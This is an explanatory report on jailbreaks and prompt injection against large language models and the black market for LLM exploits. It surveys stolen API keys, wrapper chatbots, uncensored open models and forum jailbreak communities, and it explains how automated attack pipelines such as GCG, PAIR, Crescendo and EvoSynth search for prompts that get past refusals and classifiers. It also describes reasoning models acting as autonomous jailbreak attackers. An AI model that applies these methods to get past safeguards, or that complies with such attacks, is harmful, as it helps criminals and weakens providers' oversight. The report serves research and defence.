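# Automated attacks on large language models and the black market for LLM exploits

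## What an LLM exploit is and who would want one

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that answers prompts in ordinary language or code. The companies that run the most capable LLMs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid some uses, such as writing malware or building biological weapons, and use safeguards to enforce these rules. An LLM exploit is anything that reliably makes an LLM, or the service its provider runs, do what the rules forbid. Examples include a prompt wording that gets past a refusal, a stolen key to someone else's account, and a chatbot that a criminal rents out with its refusals already bypassed. In the first years of public chatbots, people found most exploits by typing prompts and reading the responses. Software now does much of the searching, and sellers have built a black market for the exploits.

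### Reaching a model

Most customers exchange text over the internet with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Ordinary users sign in to a website. Programmers write software that sends requests to the model through the provider's application programming interface (API). Each request includes an API key, a long string of characters that identifies the account to bill and lets anyone who has it use that account.

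Opening an API account costs little. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, new API customers pay in advance, and the smallest purchase is $5. OpenAI assigns each account a "trust tier" based on its usage and payment history, which caps the balance the account can hold. As a customer spends more, OpenAI moves it to higher usage tiers, which usually allow more requests in a given time. Some models and features also require proof of identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes checks on business records or on a physical government document, sometimes with a selfie, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. A criminal can open a new account in minutes, but building up a verified account with a long record of paid bills takes longer.

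The safeguards between a request and an answer are refusal training, filters on input and output, monitors inside the model, and action against accounts. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. The filters are separate programs, which the industry calls classifiers, that read the input and output and can block either. Staff or software may later review the traffic and ban the customer.

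Providers do not apply all of these safeguards to every model. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses its real-time classifiers against chemical and biological weapons only on its more capable Claude models and relies on refusal training and usage rules for the weaker ones. Anthropic says that many widely known jailbreaks get around refusal training alone on most of today's models. The full set of safeguards works better, but UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and that the level of protection differed between companies.

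The safeguards an attacker faces also depend on how they reach the model. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its biological filters, including a life sciences company that may have up to 10,000 exempt users. Other gaps appear to have been accidental. For eleven months up to April 2026, the same filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone who got hold of one of those accounts would have faced one less layer of protection without having to invent an exploit.

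### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user enters to get an answer that the model's training or configuration should make it refuse to give. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a whole area of harm, such as biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that a novice building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that produced only one paragraph would be of little help.

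In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's interest. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score job applications. One applicant adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter has asked for nothing improper, and the applicant never accesses the recruiter's system directly.

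People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, has complained about it. Under his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application combines a trusted prompt from its developer with untrusted text from someone else.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw in SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that an LLM has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix,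 and that designers should limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

### Four kinds of goods

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells security products, finds jailbreak wrappers, chatbots, prompt packs, altered open models, stolen accounts and hijacked API keys on offer. These fall into four categories: jailbreak techniques, access to models, wrapper services and uncensored models.

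A technique is knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards. It may be a static attack, which is fixed in advance, or a dynamic one, which changes in response to the model's replies. It may also come as an attack pipeline, which is software that generates candidate attacks, tries them on a target model, scores the replies and keeps what works. Such a pipeline commonly uses an attacker model to write the attempts and a judge model to score the target's replies. Buying a technique saves the buyer the work of searching for one, but the buyer still needs an account to use it on and risks losing that account.

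Access means an account or key that belongs to someone else. The buyer gets the use of the victim's identity and payment history, and the victim is billed. Security people call it LLMjacking when thieves use stolen credentials or exposed servers to run LLM queries at the victim's expense. An OpenAI bill can keep growing because automatic recharging is on unless the customer turns it off during setup, and a monthly cap on recharges is optional. Some sellers keep the keys and sell the use of them through a relay, a server that takes requests from many customers and forwards them to a provider through accounts or keys the operator controls. A stolen account may also hold the victim's uploaded files and past conversations, which Rapid7 counts as a separate danger to companies. Access alone does not remove a model's refusals unless the provider has exempted the account.

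A wrapper service is a paid chatbot that passes requests to someone else's model with instructions meant to stop it refusing. It suits customers who don't want to learn a technique or manage accounts. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues took apart several of these services using samples from 2023. They read the source code where sellers supplied it and watched the network traffic where it wasn't available, and found that BadGPT, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The customer pays for convenience and distance from the model's provider, but has to trust a criminal with his requests. That trust is often misplaced. Lin and colleagues paid for three services, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and never received access to any of them.

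An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. A buyer who runs an uncensored model on his own machine has no provider to watch him, ban him or change the model. Since anyone can download such models, a seller mostly adds setup and hosting. Some of the "criminal" chatbots that Lin and colleagues examined were public models of this kind with setup and hosting added. FreedomGPT, for instance, pointed to a publicly available uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. Buyers can't get the strongest models from companies such as Anthropic this way, because those companies keep the parameters secret.

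### How far the comparison with software exploits goes

The trade takes its terms from computer security, where an exploit is code or data that uses a flaw in a program to make it misbehave. The most prized exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The NCSC and AISI have also likened rewards for reporting safeguard bypasses to the disclosure programmes that make ordinary software safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The analogy with software is useful, but LLM exploits behave differently in ways that affect what a buyer gets.

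An LLM exploit may work only some of the time. A good software exploit usually succeeds every time on the version it was made for, but an LLM may refuse a prompt once and answer it later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf, that combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. It worked about half the time, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a one-half chance per attempt, five attempts give about a 97% chance of at least one success.

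Assuming that attempts are independent is generous, however. The usual measure, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a compliant answer. An ASR of 50% could mean that every request works half the time or that half the requests never work, and retrying helps only in the first case. A compliant answer may also be a poor one. Anthropic reports, from limited testing, that most of the jailbreaks it has seen make the model less capable, sometimes much less.

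Many LLM exploits are also just text, which anyone who sees it can copy. Software exploits can leak too, but using one often takes skill, while using a static jailbreak may only require pasting it. Anthropic cites this in arguing that a would-be weapon maker is unlikely to buy a strong universal jailbreak. The seller would have to find a few customers who all kept quiet, even though any of them could take the text to Anthropic and claim a bounty of up to $45,000. The argument is reasonable for strong universal jailbreaks, which are rare, but much weaker for a prompt that helps with scams, because the seller can sell it to everyone and replace it when it stops working. It also doesn't cover a pipeline that generates exploits, because the owner can hand over one exploit and keep the pipeline to produce more.

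The provider of a hosted model can block an exploit for all users at once by changing the filter on its own computers, whereas a fix to ordinary software works only once users install the update, which many are slow to do. OpenAI deployed fixes for the CAISI attack within one business day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, though they quote Google as saying that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that testers had reported to it, though more slowly than it had hoped. Access to a hosted model can also be shut off entirely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged jailbreak for hacking tasks led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within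 days of its launch in June 2026. Neither remedy works on an uncensored model that someone already has on their own computer.

Even if a company patches an exploit quickly, the attacker may be able to use it on other models. A software exploit usually works only on the program it was written for, unless other programs share the faulty component. Jailbreaks sometimes carry over between models from different companies. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that how well a jailbreak transfers depends on how strongly it works on the first model and how similar the two models' internal representations of text are. A seller who promises a prompt that works on every model is therefore promising too much. Still, a fix at one company may leave the same flaw in another's model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the confidentiality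 agreements around bounties make it unclear whether the finder may warn the second company.

Lastly, the provider can see the exploit in use. A software exploit runs on the victim's machine, where the software's maker can't see it, but every prompt to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and those were only the cases with enough detail to study. The provider may still miss misuse in the traffic it sees. Anthropic's risk report says that the company had given less priority to reviewing traffic after the fact for biological misuse, because the results were not "actionable enough". Its later post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 lists such offline monitoring among the layers against hacking, but does not say how much it catches. Relays also hide users from the provider, which sees the relay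 operator's accounts and not the people behind them.

### Three things that go by the name of criminal AI

Much of the writing on "criminal AI" doesn't distinguish between attacks on LLMs, ordinary hacking done with an LLM's help, and LLM services sold to criminals. Rapid7's survey, for example, lists BruteForceAI alongside the WormGPT chatbots. BruteForceAI uses an LLM to analyse login forms and aim its password attacks better, and its victim is whoever owns the login page. The WormGPT chatbots are products for sale, and those that wrap a hosted model depend on an attack on that model. Counting such cases together gives a large total that doesn't measure any one kind of activity.

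This report covers attacks on LLMs and the sale of LLM services. Hacking with an LLM's help is relevant because it creates much of the demand for exploits. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 had used AI to write malware or similar tools. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could study, so the percentage is weak evidence about criminals in general. It also doesn't show how many of those accounts needed a jailbreak.

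People other than hackers might also buy LLM exploits. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) names suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals among those who misused Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Rival companies may want access for reasons other than ordinary crime. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of copying its models.

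People who sell jailbreaks, or claim to, have noticed the interest. The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, another security vendor, describes offers of jailbreaks for named Claude models in underground channels in 2026. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged", and an offer is poor evidence that a jailbreak works.

A lot of criminal work needs no exploit, because requests to translate a message to a victim or debug a script look much like what honest customers ask for. When a safeguard does block a request, getting past it is worth only what the model can add to the tools the buyer already has. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because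 every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

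## Hand-written jailbreaks and the communities that share them

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of the year users were posting prompts that got past its refusals. The best known, DAN (short for "do anything now"), told the model to play a character who ignored OpenAI's rules. Anyone who could write a paragraph could try writing a similar prompt. A Reddit forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months.

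For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on prompt-sharing websites, in public datasets and on Discord servers, which people join by invitation. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels.

### How the prompts spread

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. A small core of 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for over 100 days. The busiest account shared 36 prompts across three Discord servers in 250 days and adapted its GPT-3.5 jailbreaks to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

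Readers did much of the testing of shared prompts. Users of the website JailbreakChat voted on whether each prompt worked, and people on other sites argued about this in the comments. Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 clusters. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The eleven largest lasted 208 days on average and drew in 24 accounts each. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied the prompts that worked, but their own tests give this only weak support. Prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small clusters.

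Contributors also seem to have repaired their prompts when OpenAI changed its models. The average jailbreak was longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions with stronger security. Some contributors tried to avoid provoking a patch. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other not to post it publicly. Any count of public prompts therefore misses some of the better-guarded ones.

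### What the prompts did and how well they worked

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from many of the same places and sorted them into five families. They combined the prompts with 161 forbidden requests, on topics such as malware, hate speech and misinformation, and sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2.

| Family | General idea | Prompts | Responses that were not refusals |
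|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | Presents the request as research, testing or a joke | 10 | 21% |
| Role play | Sets the request inside a character or story | 141 | 24% |
| Structured response | Dictates the form of the answer | 42 | 20% |
| Virtual AI simulation | Asks the model to imitate an AI with other rules | 218 | 27% |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these | 37 | 29% |

The last column is generous to the attacker, because it counts any response that was not a refusal, even a useless one. Yu and colleagues therefore had people grade each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. For each request they made five attempts, took the best grade, and averaged these best grades over all the requests:

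EMH = (1/|*Q*|) Σ max(*s*₁, …, *s*₅)

Here EMH is "expected maximum harmfulness", |*Q*| is the number of requests, and *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the five grades for one request. The families scored between 0.70 and 0.95 out of 3. An average below 1 means that for most requests, even the best of five attempts got no better than an uninformative reply.

Only four of the 448 prompts did well across all the subjects and all three models. Yu and colleagues found that renaming the fictional AI in the strongest prompt made little difference, while removing either of two core instructions cut the prompt's success rate by almost half. Many of the DAN variants in circulation differed only in such names, so there were far fewer distinct ideas than prompts.

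Shen and colleagues reported much higher success rates. They took five prompts from each of the eleven largest clusters and tried each prompt five times on 390 questions, for 107,250 samples. On GPT-3.5 the average prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time and the best 99.8%. However, the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the list included topics such as political lobbying and legal opinions, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model usually discussed. On lobbying, adding a jailbreak lowered the success rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. On questions about illegal activity, which are a better test, the model answered 5.3% without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average one and 100% with the best.

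Even 51.7% is about twice the rate Yu and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues tested 448 prompts, leaving out those that forum users had voted down, while Shen and colleagues tested 55 from the largest clusters. Only one of the three models Yu and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5. Patching may also explain part of the gap, since Shen and colleagues ran their main test on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. In both studies, a typical forum prompt was unreliable, but a few worked nearly everywhere.

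Writing a new jailbreak did not take much expertise either. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people, half of them self-described novices, to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story, with unlimited attempts. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking, which failed every time. Many of them then found something that worked, including a kind of pretext that was not in the 448 collected prompts. The self-described experts did better, mostly by imitating prompts they already knew. Letting half of the participants use ChatGPT to help write their prompts made no statistically significant difference, although a study of this size could miss a modest one.

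### Where the communities are in 2026

Jailbreaking has since spread to more platforms, which now serve different purposes. Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, explained in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people come across jailbreaking on the message board 4chan, develop techniques together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. X is used for promotion and leads people to the Discord servers, though Aliapoulios calls this part "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

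Other evidence fits parts of this description. People were already developing jailbreaks on Discord in 2023, as the 250-day account and the requests for secrecy show. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* also found far more adverts on Telegram than on other platforms, though it counted adverts for AI services of every kind. But jailbreaks are shared on more than four platforms. Shen and colleagues found that prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks from September 2023. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* lists GitHub repositories, forums and private messages among the places where the security vendor Bitsight saw jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026.

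The people involved are also varied, and many sell nothing. Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes users of Reddit, 4chan and Discord teaching one another to get around the filters on chatbots that play characters. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found "sovereign citizens", who reject the authority of the state, sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Breaking a provider's rules is often legal, which is one reason criminals are hard to identify among these users, according to IT Brew. But criminals draw on the same knowledge. ReliaQuest, another security vendor, reports that criminals on the forums it watches now put less effort into building their own models and more into jailbreaking mainstream ones or using uncensored ones.

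### The claims about Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how quickly these communities react and how little evidence their claims provide. Anthropic had restricted the model's use for hacking and biology. When classifiers detect a request in either area, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

On 10 June, ZeroFox saw a Russian-speaking member of a dark web forum claim to have extracted Fable 5's system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives its model) and used weaknesses in it to get around the model's limits on security topics. He posted a demonstration and a file with the full jailbreak. The claim remains unverified, and ZeroFox does not report testing the file. On another forum, someone asked whether anybody had tested a jailbreak on the new models. ZeroFox found nobody offering a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram in the week after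 the release.

A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed more publicly, on X, that he had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) stated as fact that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic denied it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest held only general information already in public sources. SecurityWeek reports no independent test of either side's account.

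Part of this dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic says that a true jailbreak must defeat its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It concedes that persistent prompting can overcome refusals in nearly any LLM, but says that its classifiers keep working when that happens. Overcoming Fable 5's refusals is a jailbreak by the ordinary definition, though not a very dangerous one if the classifiers do keep working.

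A third claim reached the US government. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic accepts that the reported technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company also found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked for an opinion and who says the company did not pay her, told The Atlantic that Fable 5 had refused to look for flaws in deliberately insecure code but had complied with a request to repair it. The repair request therefore got past a refusal, although Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris calling this "the model working as intended".

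The broadest test came from 0DIN, a security company that keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that when the company re-ran them on successive Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN interprets the decline as real progress by Anthropic. However, the Fable 5 figure is hard to compare with the others because Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, before the tests were complete. The counts are also 0DIN's own, and a working jailbreak in its catalogue does not necessarily produce anything dangerous.

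### Why old prompts are useful to software

0DIN's result also shows that patching one model does not make a collection of old jailbreaks worthless. Shen and colleagues found evidence of why in 2023, when they ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November model refused even to add one and one when the request was attached to a blocked prompt. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, whatever the user was asking for.

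A safeguard that blocks known jailbreak prompts depends heavily on their wording. When Shen and colleagues automatically reworded the blocked prompts, the best one's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and they typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on a blocked prompt. A provider that blocks only the exact text of a jailbreak leaves its idea available to anyone who can rephrase it, and an LLM can do this cheaply and repeatedly. Rewording is less likely to get past a filter that checks the model's answer, because a dangerous answer is dangerous however the user phrased the question.

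Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* describes a shift, apparently among people who trade techniques, from jailbreak prompts that can simply be pasted to repeatable workflows that include testing and retries. One of the 92 participants in the study by Yu and colleagues had already worked this way by hand. The participant had one LLM write a prompt, gave it to the target, and then gave the target's reply to the first model so that it could improve the next attempt.

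Yu and colleagues then replaced the person with software. They started it on 766 prompts that had failed in the study, and it made 729 of them work within 100 rounds. The test was easy, since it used only one request, for fake news, and targeted GPT-3.5. The other 37 prompts were bare requests of a sentence or two, and rewording them and adding emphasis was not enough to make them work. Yu and colleagues concluded that the software also needed tricks such as a fictional setting, which people had been posting on forums since 2022.

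## How an automated attack pipeline works

Other attack pipelines are more elaborate than the one Yu and colleagues built, but they use the same basic loop. They work through hundreds of requests, hold whole conversations with the target and, in some cases, write their own attack programs.

### The loop

A pipeline starts with a list of goals, requests the target model ought to refuse. Researchers often take theirs from HarmBench, a public collection that covers topics from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation. For each goal, a generator writes a candidate attack, the pipeline sends it to the target, and a judge scores the reply. The pipeline saves the candidate and its score in a memory that the generator uses for its next attempt. The loop usually ends when an attack works or the query budget runs out.

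Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, built a pipeline called EvoSynth that has all of these parts. Its judge grades each reply from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and only a 5 counts as a success. It can send the target at most 180 queries per request. Its memory holds the attack programs it has written so far, each with a number *Q* that estimates how well the program works in a given situation. After each session, the software updates the estimate with the judge's verdict *R*:

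*Q*(new) = (1 − *η*) × *Q*(old) + *η* × *R*

The learning rate *η* sets how far each new result moves the estimate towards *R*. If it is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, so one lucky success has only a small effect. EvoSynth then chooses programs with a high *Q* more often but still tries the others sometimes, because a program that failed on one request may work on another.

A flaw in any of these parts, including the goals, can make the result misleading. A high success rate is weak evidence that an attack works if the target would have answered many of the requests anyway, as happened with the political questions in Shen and colleagues' list. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports that two established sets of harmful requests contain many that are redundant or make no sense, such as requests for videos.

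A lenient judge does more damage because the search depends on its scores. If the judge gives high marks to confident nonsense, the generator will keep producing attacks that elicit it. Researchers also set different thresholds for success. On EvoSynth's five-point scale, a 4 means that the reply contains forbidden material but doesn't fully meet the request, and EvoSynth does not count it as a success. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) uses a similar scale but counts both 4 and 5 as successes.

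Even a strict judge makes mistakes. Hagendorff and colleagues had three LLMs score every reply from 0 to 5. Agreement between the judges averaged 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample of 100 replies, their average scores were close to the researchers' own, which supports the overall trend. But the researchers could check the facts in only some of the replies, and a judge may give full marks to instructions that would fail in practice.

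The generator tends to repeat whatever works, so a hundred successful attacks may all rely on one exploit that a single patch would stop. Chen and colleagues checked for this by using numerical representations of the text to measure how far apart the attacks were in meaning. The median distance between two EvoSynth attacks was about 0.82, compared with 0.63 for X-Teaming, an earlier pipeline. They take this as strong evidence that EvoSynth invents new mechanisms, but it is weaker than they claim because two prompts can tell very different stories and still rely on the same trick.

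Retries can also inflate the reported success rate. *AB jailbreaking* describes a pipeline in which one LLM writes several variants of an attack, another filters them, and an optimiser adds a string of tokens to each. On five older open-weight models, the average success rate was 93% counted over each dataset but 55.7% counted by variant, presumably because the dataset figure treats a request as broken if any of its variants works.

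The last common fault is overfitting, in which the search produces attacks that exploit the quirks of one model or request and fail on others. Researchers guard against it by testing the finished attacks on requests and models not used in the search.

### Searching with the model's internals

The pipelines of 2023 automated the wording of the attack. In that year Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to a forbidden request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to produce a chosen text, such as the opening of a compliant answer. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the suffix is *x* and the chosen text consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, GCG tries to minimise the loss

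*L*(*x*) = − Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | request, *x*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the chosen text, given everything before it. The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the text and grows as the text becomes less likely.

Trying every suffix is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG narrows the search with the gradient, which is calculated from the model's parameters and estimates how each possible token swap would change the loss. It tests a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats the process. Every attempt gets an exact score, so the search can make tiny improvements long before the model complies with any request.

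GCG needs the target's parameters, so it runs only on open-weight models. An attacker can try the suffix on a hosted model, but it may not work there. The suffixes also tend to be gibberish, and Hagendorff and colleagues point out that a filter can detect them simply because the text is so improbable.

Researchers have published many variations since. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) compared 33 methods of this general kind from 2019 to 2026, giving each the same amount of computing. On a test that removed features specific to jailbreaking, the original GCG still came eighth, ahead of most of the later methods. Some of those methods were at a disadvantage because they relied partly on the removed features.

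### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

Later in 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR replaces the token search with a second LLM, which writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and the judge's score, and writes a better prompt. This automated what one participant in Yu and colleagues' study had done by hand. PAIR produces ordinary language and needs no access to the target's parameters, so it works on hosted models. The paper's title gives the number of queries as twenty, whereas GCG may try thousands of token swaps.

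PAIR sends the target only the latest prompt, but the pipelines that followed automated whole conversations. Crescendo starts with harmless messages and gradually escalates. X-Teaming divides the work between several LLM agents that plan the conversation, write the messages and revise the plan when it stalls. In both cases, the software applied a general approach that people had already worked out.

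EvoSynth goes a step further by changing the attack method itself. One LLM agent proposes an approach to a request, and another writes a program that turns the request into an attack. A third agent chooses a program and conducts the conversation. After a failure, a coordinator decides which agent should try again, and the programming agent may rewrite its code. Chen and colleagues compared EvoSynth with older pipelines on the HarmBench requests, allowing the older ones at least as many queries. Success rates for four of the pipelines were as follows:

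| Target | PAIR | Crescendo | X-Teaming | EvoSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 58.0% | 6.0% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 46.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.0% | 42.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.0% | 62.5% | 83.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 58.0% | 82.0% | 98.0% |
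| Average | 65.0% | 35.4% | 85.7% | 95.9% |

The pipelines differ most on Claude Sonnet 4.5. PAIR, then two years old, still broke most of the other models more than half the time, so a provider could look well or badly defended depending on which attack it tested. Much of EvoSynth's advantage seems to come from writing code. When Chen and colleagues replaced the programming agent with something simpler, the average success rate fell from 95.9% to 68.1%, close to PAIR's. Replacing the agent that proposes approaches lowered the average by only 4.8 percentage points. About 90% of sessions succeeded within six rounds of refinement.

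Chen and colleagues' claim that the programs carry over between requests is less well supported. They report that EvoSynth used about a fifth of its programs on more than 80% of the requests, and they call these programs universal. But that figure measures how often the pipeline chose a program, not how often the program worked.

The comparison with older pipelines also depends on how well Chen and colleagues ran them. Dou and Yang ran an existing implementation of Crescendo on the same Llama 3.1 8B model, also with HarmBench requests, and it succeeded 87.5% of the time, against 58% in Chen and colleagues' test. X-Teaming succeeded 65% of the time in Dou and Yang's test, against 82% in Chen and colleagues'. Dou and Yang's looser definition of success could help explain the higher Crescendo result but not the lower X-Teaming one. They also limited each conversation to seven turns. A success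 rate therefore applies to a particular implementation, judge and budget, so small differences between published attacks probably mean little.

### Reasoning models that plan conversations

PAIR, X-Teaming and EvoSynth all use a lot of purpose-built software around the attacker model. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, Hagendorff and colleagues asked whether a reasoning model could carry out attacks without it. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are hidden from the target of an attack.

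The researchers used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received one system prompt containing a harmful goal, suggested ways of persuading the target and advice on handling refusals. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, with no further help from the researchers. The 70 goals covered seven categories, including cybercrime, poisons, weapons and self-harm. In total, the attackers sent the targets 4 × 9 × 70 × 10 = 25,200 messages.

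A jailbreak counted only if the reply earned the top score of 5, for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The article gives these rates for seven of the nine targets:

| Target | Goals with a top-scoring reply | Share of the 70 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4% |
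| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0% |

The four targets were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted far better than the rest, refusing in about half of its replies. DeepSeek-V3 refused in 4%. Grok 3 added disclaimers such as "for educational purposes" to 60% of its replies, but these don't stop anyone from using what follows.

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at some point. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) repeats the figure without this explanation, so a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that a reasoning model will break whatever it attacks. The results in the table also favor the attackers, because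 each target faced all four of them. Counted by individual reply, top scores ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. The overall rate may still matter more to an attacker who wants one good answer and has several models to try.

Of the four attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop after a success, in some cases because of its own safety training, while Grok 3 Mini carried on and asked for more detail. Refusal training can therefore affect how useful a model is as an attacker, as well as how it behaves as a target.

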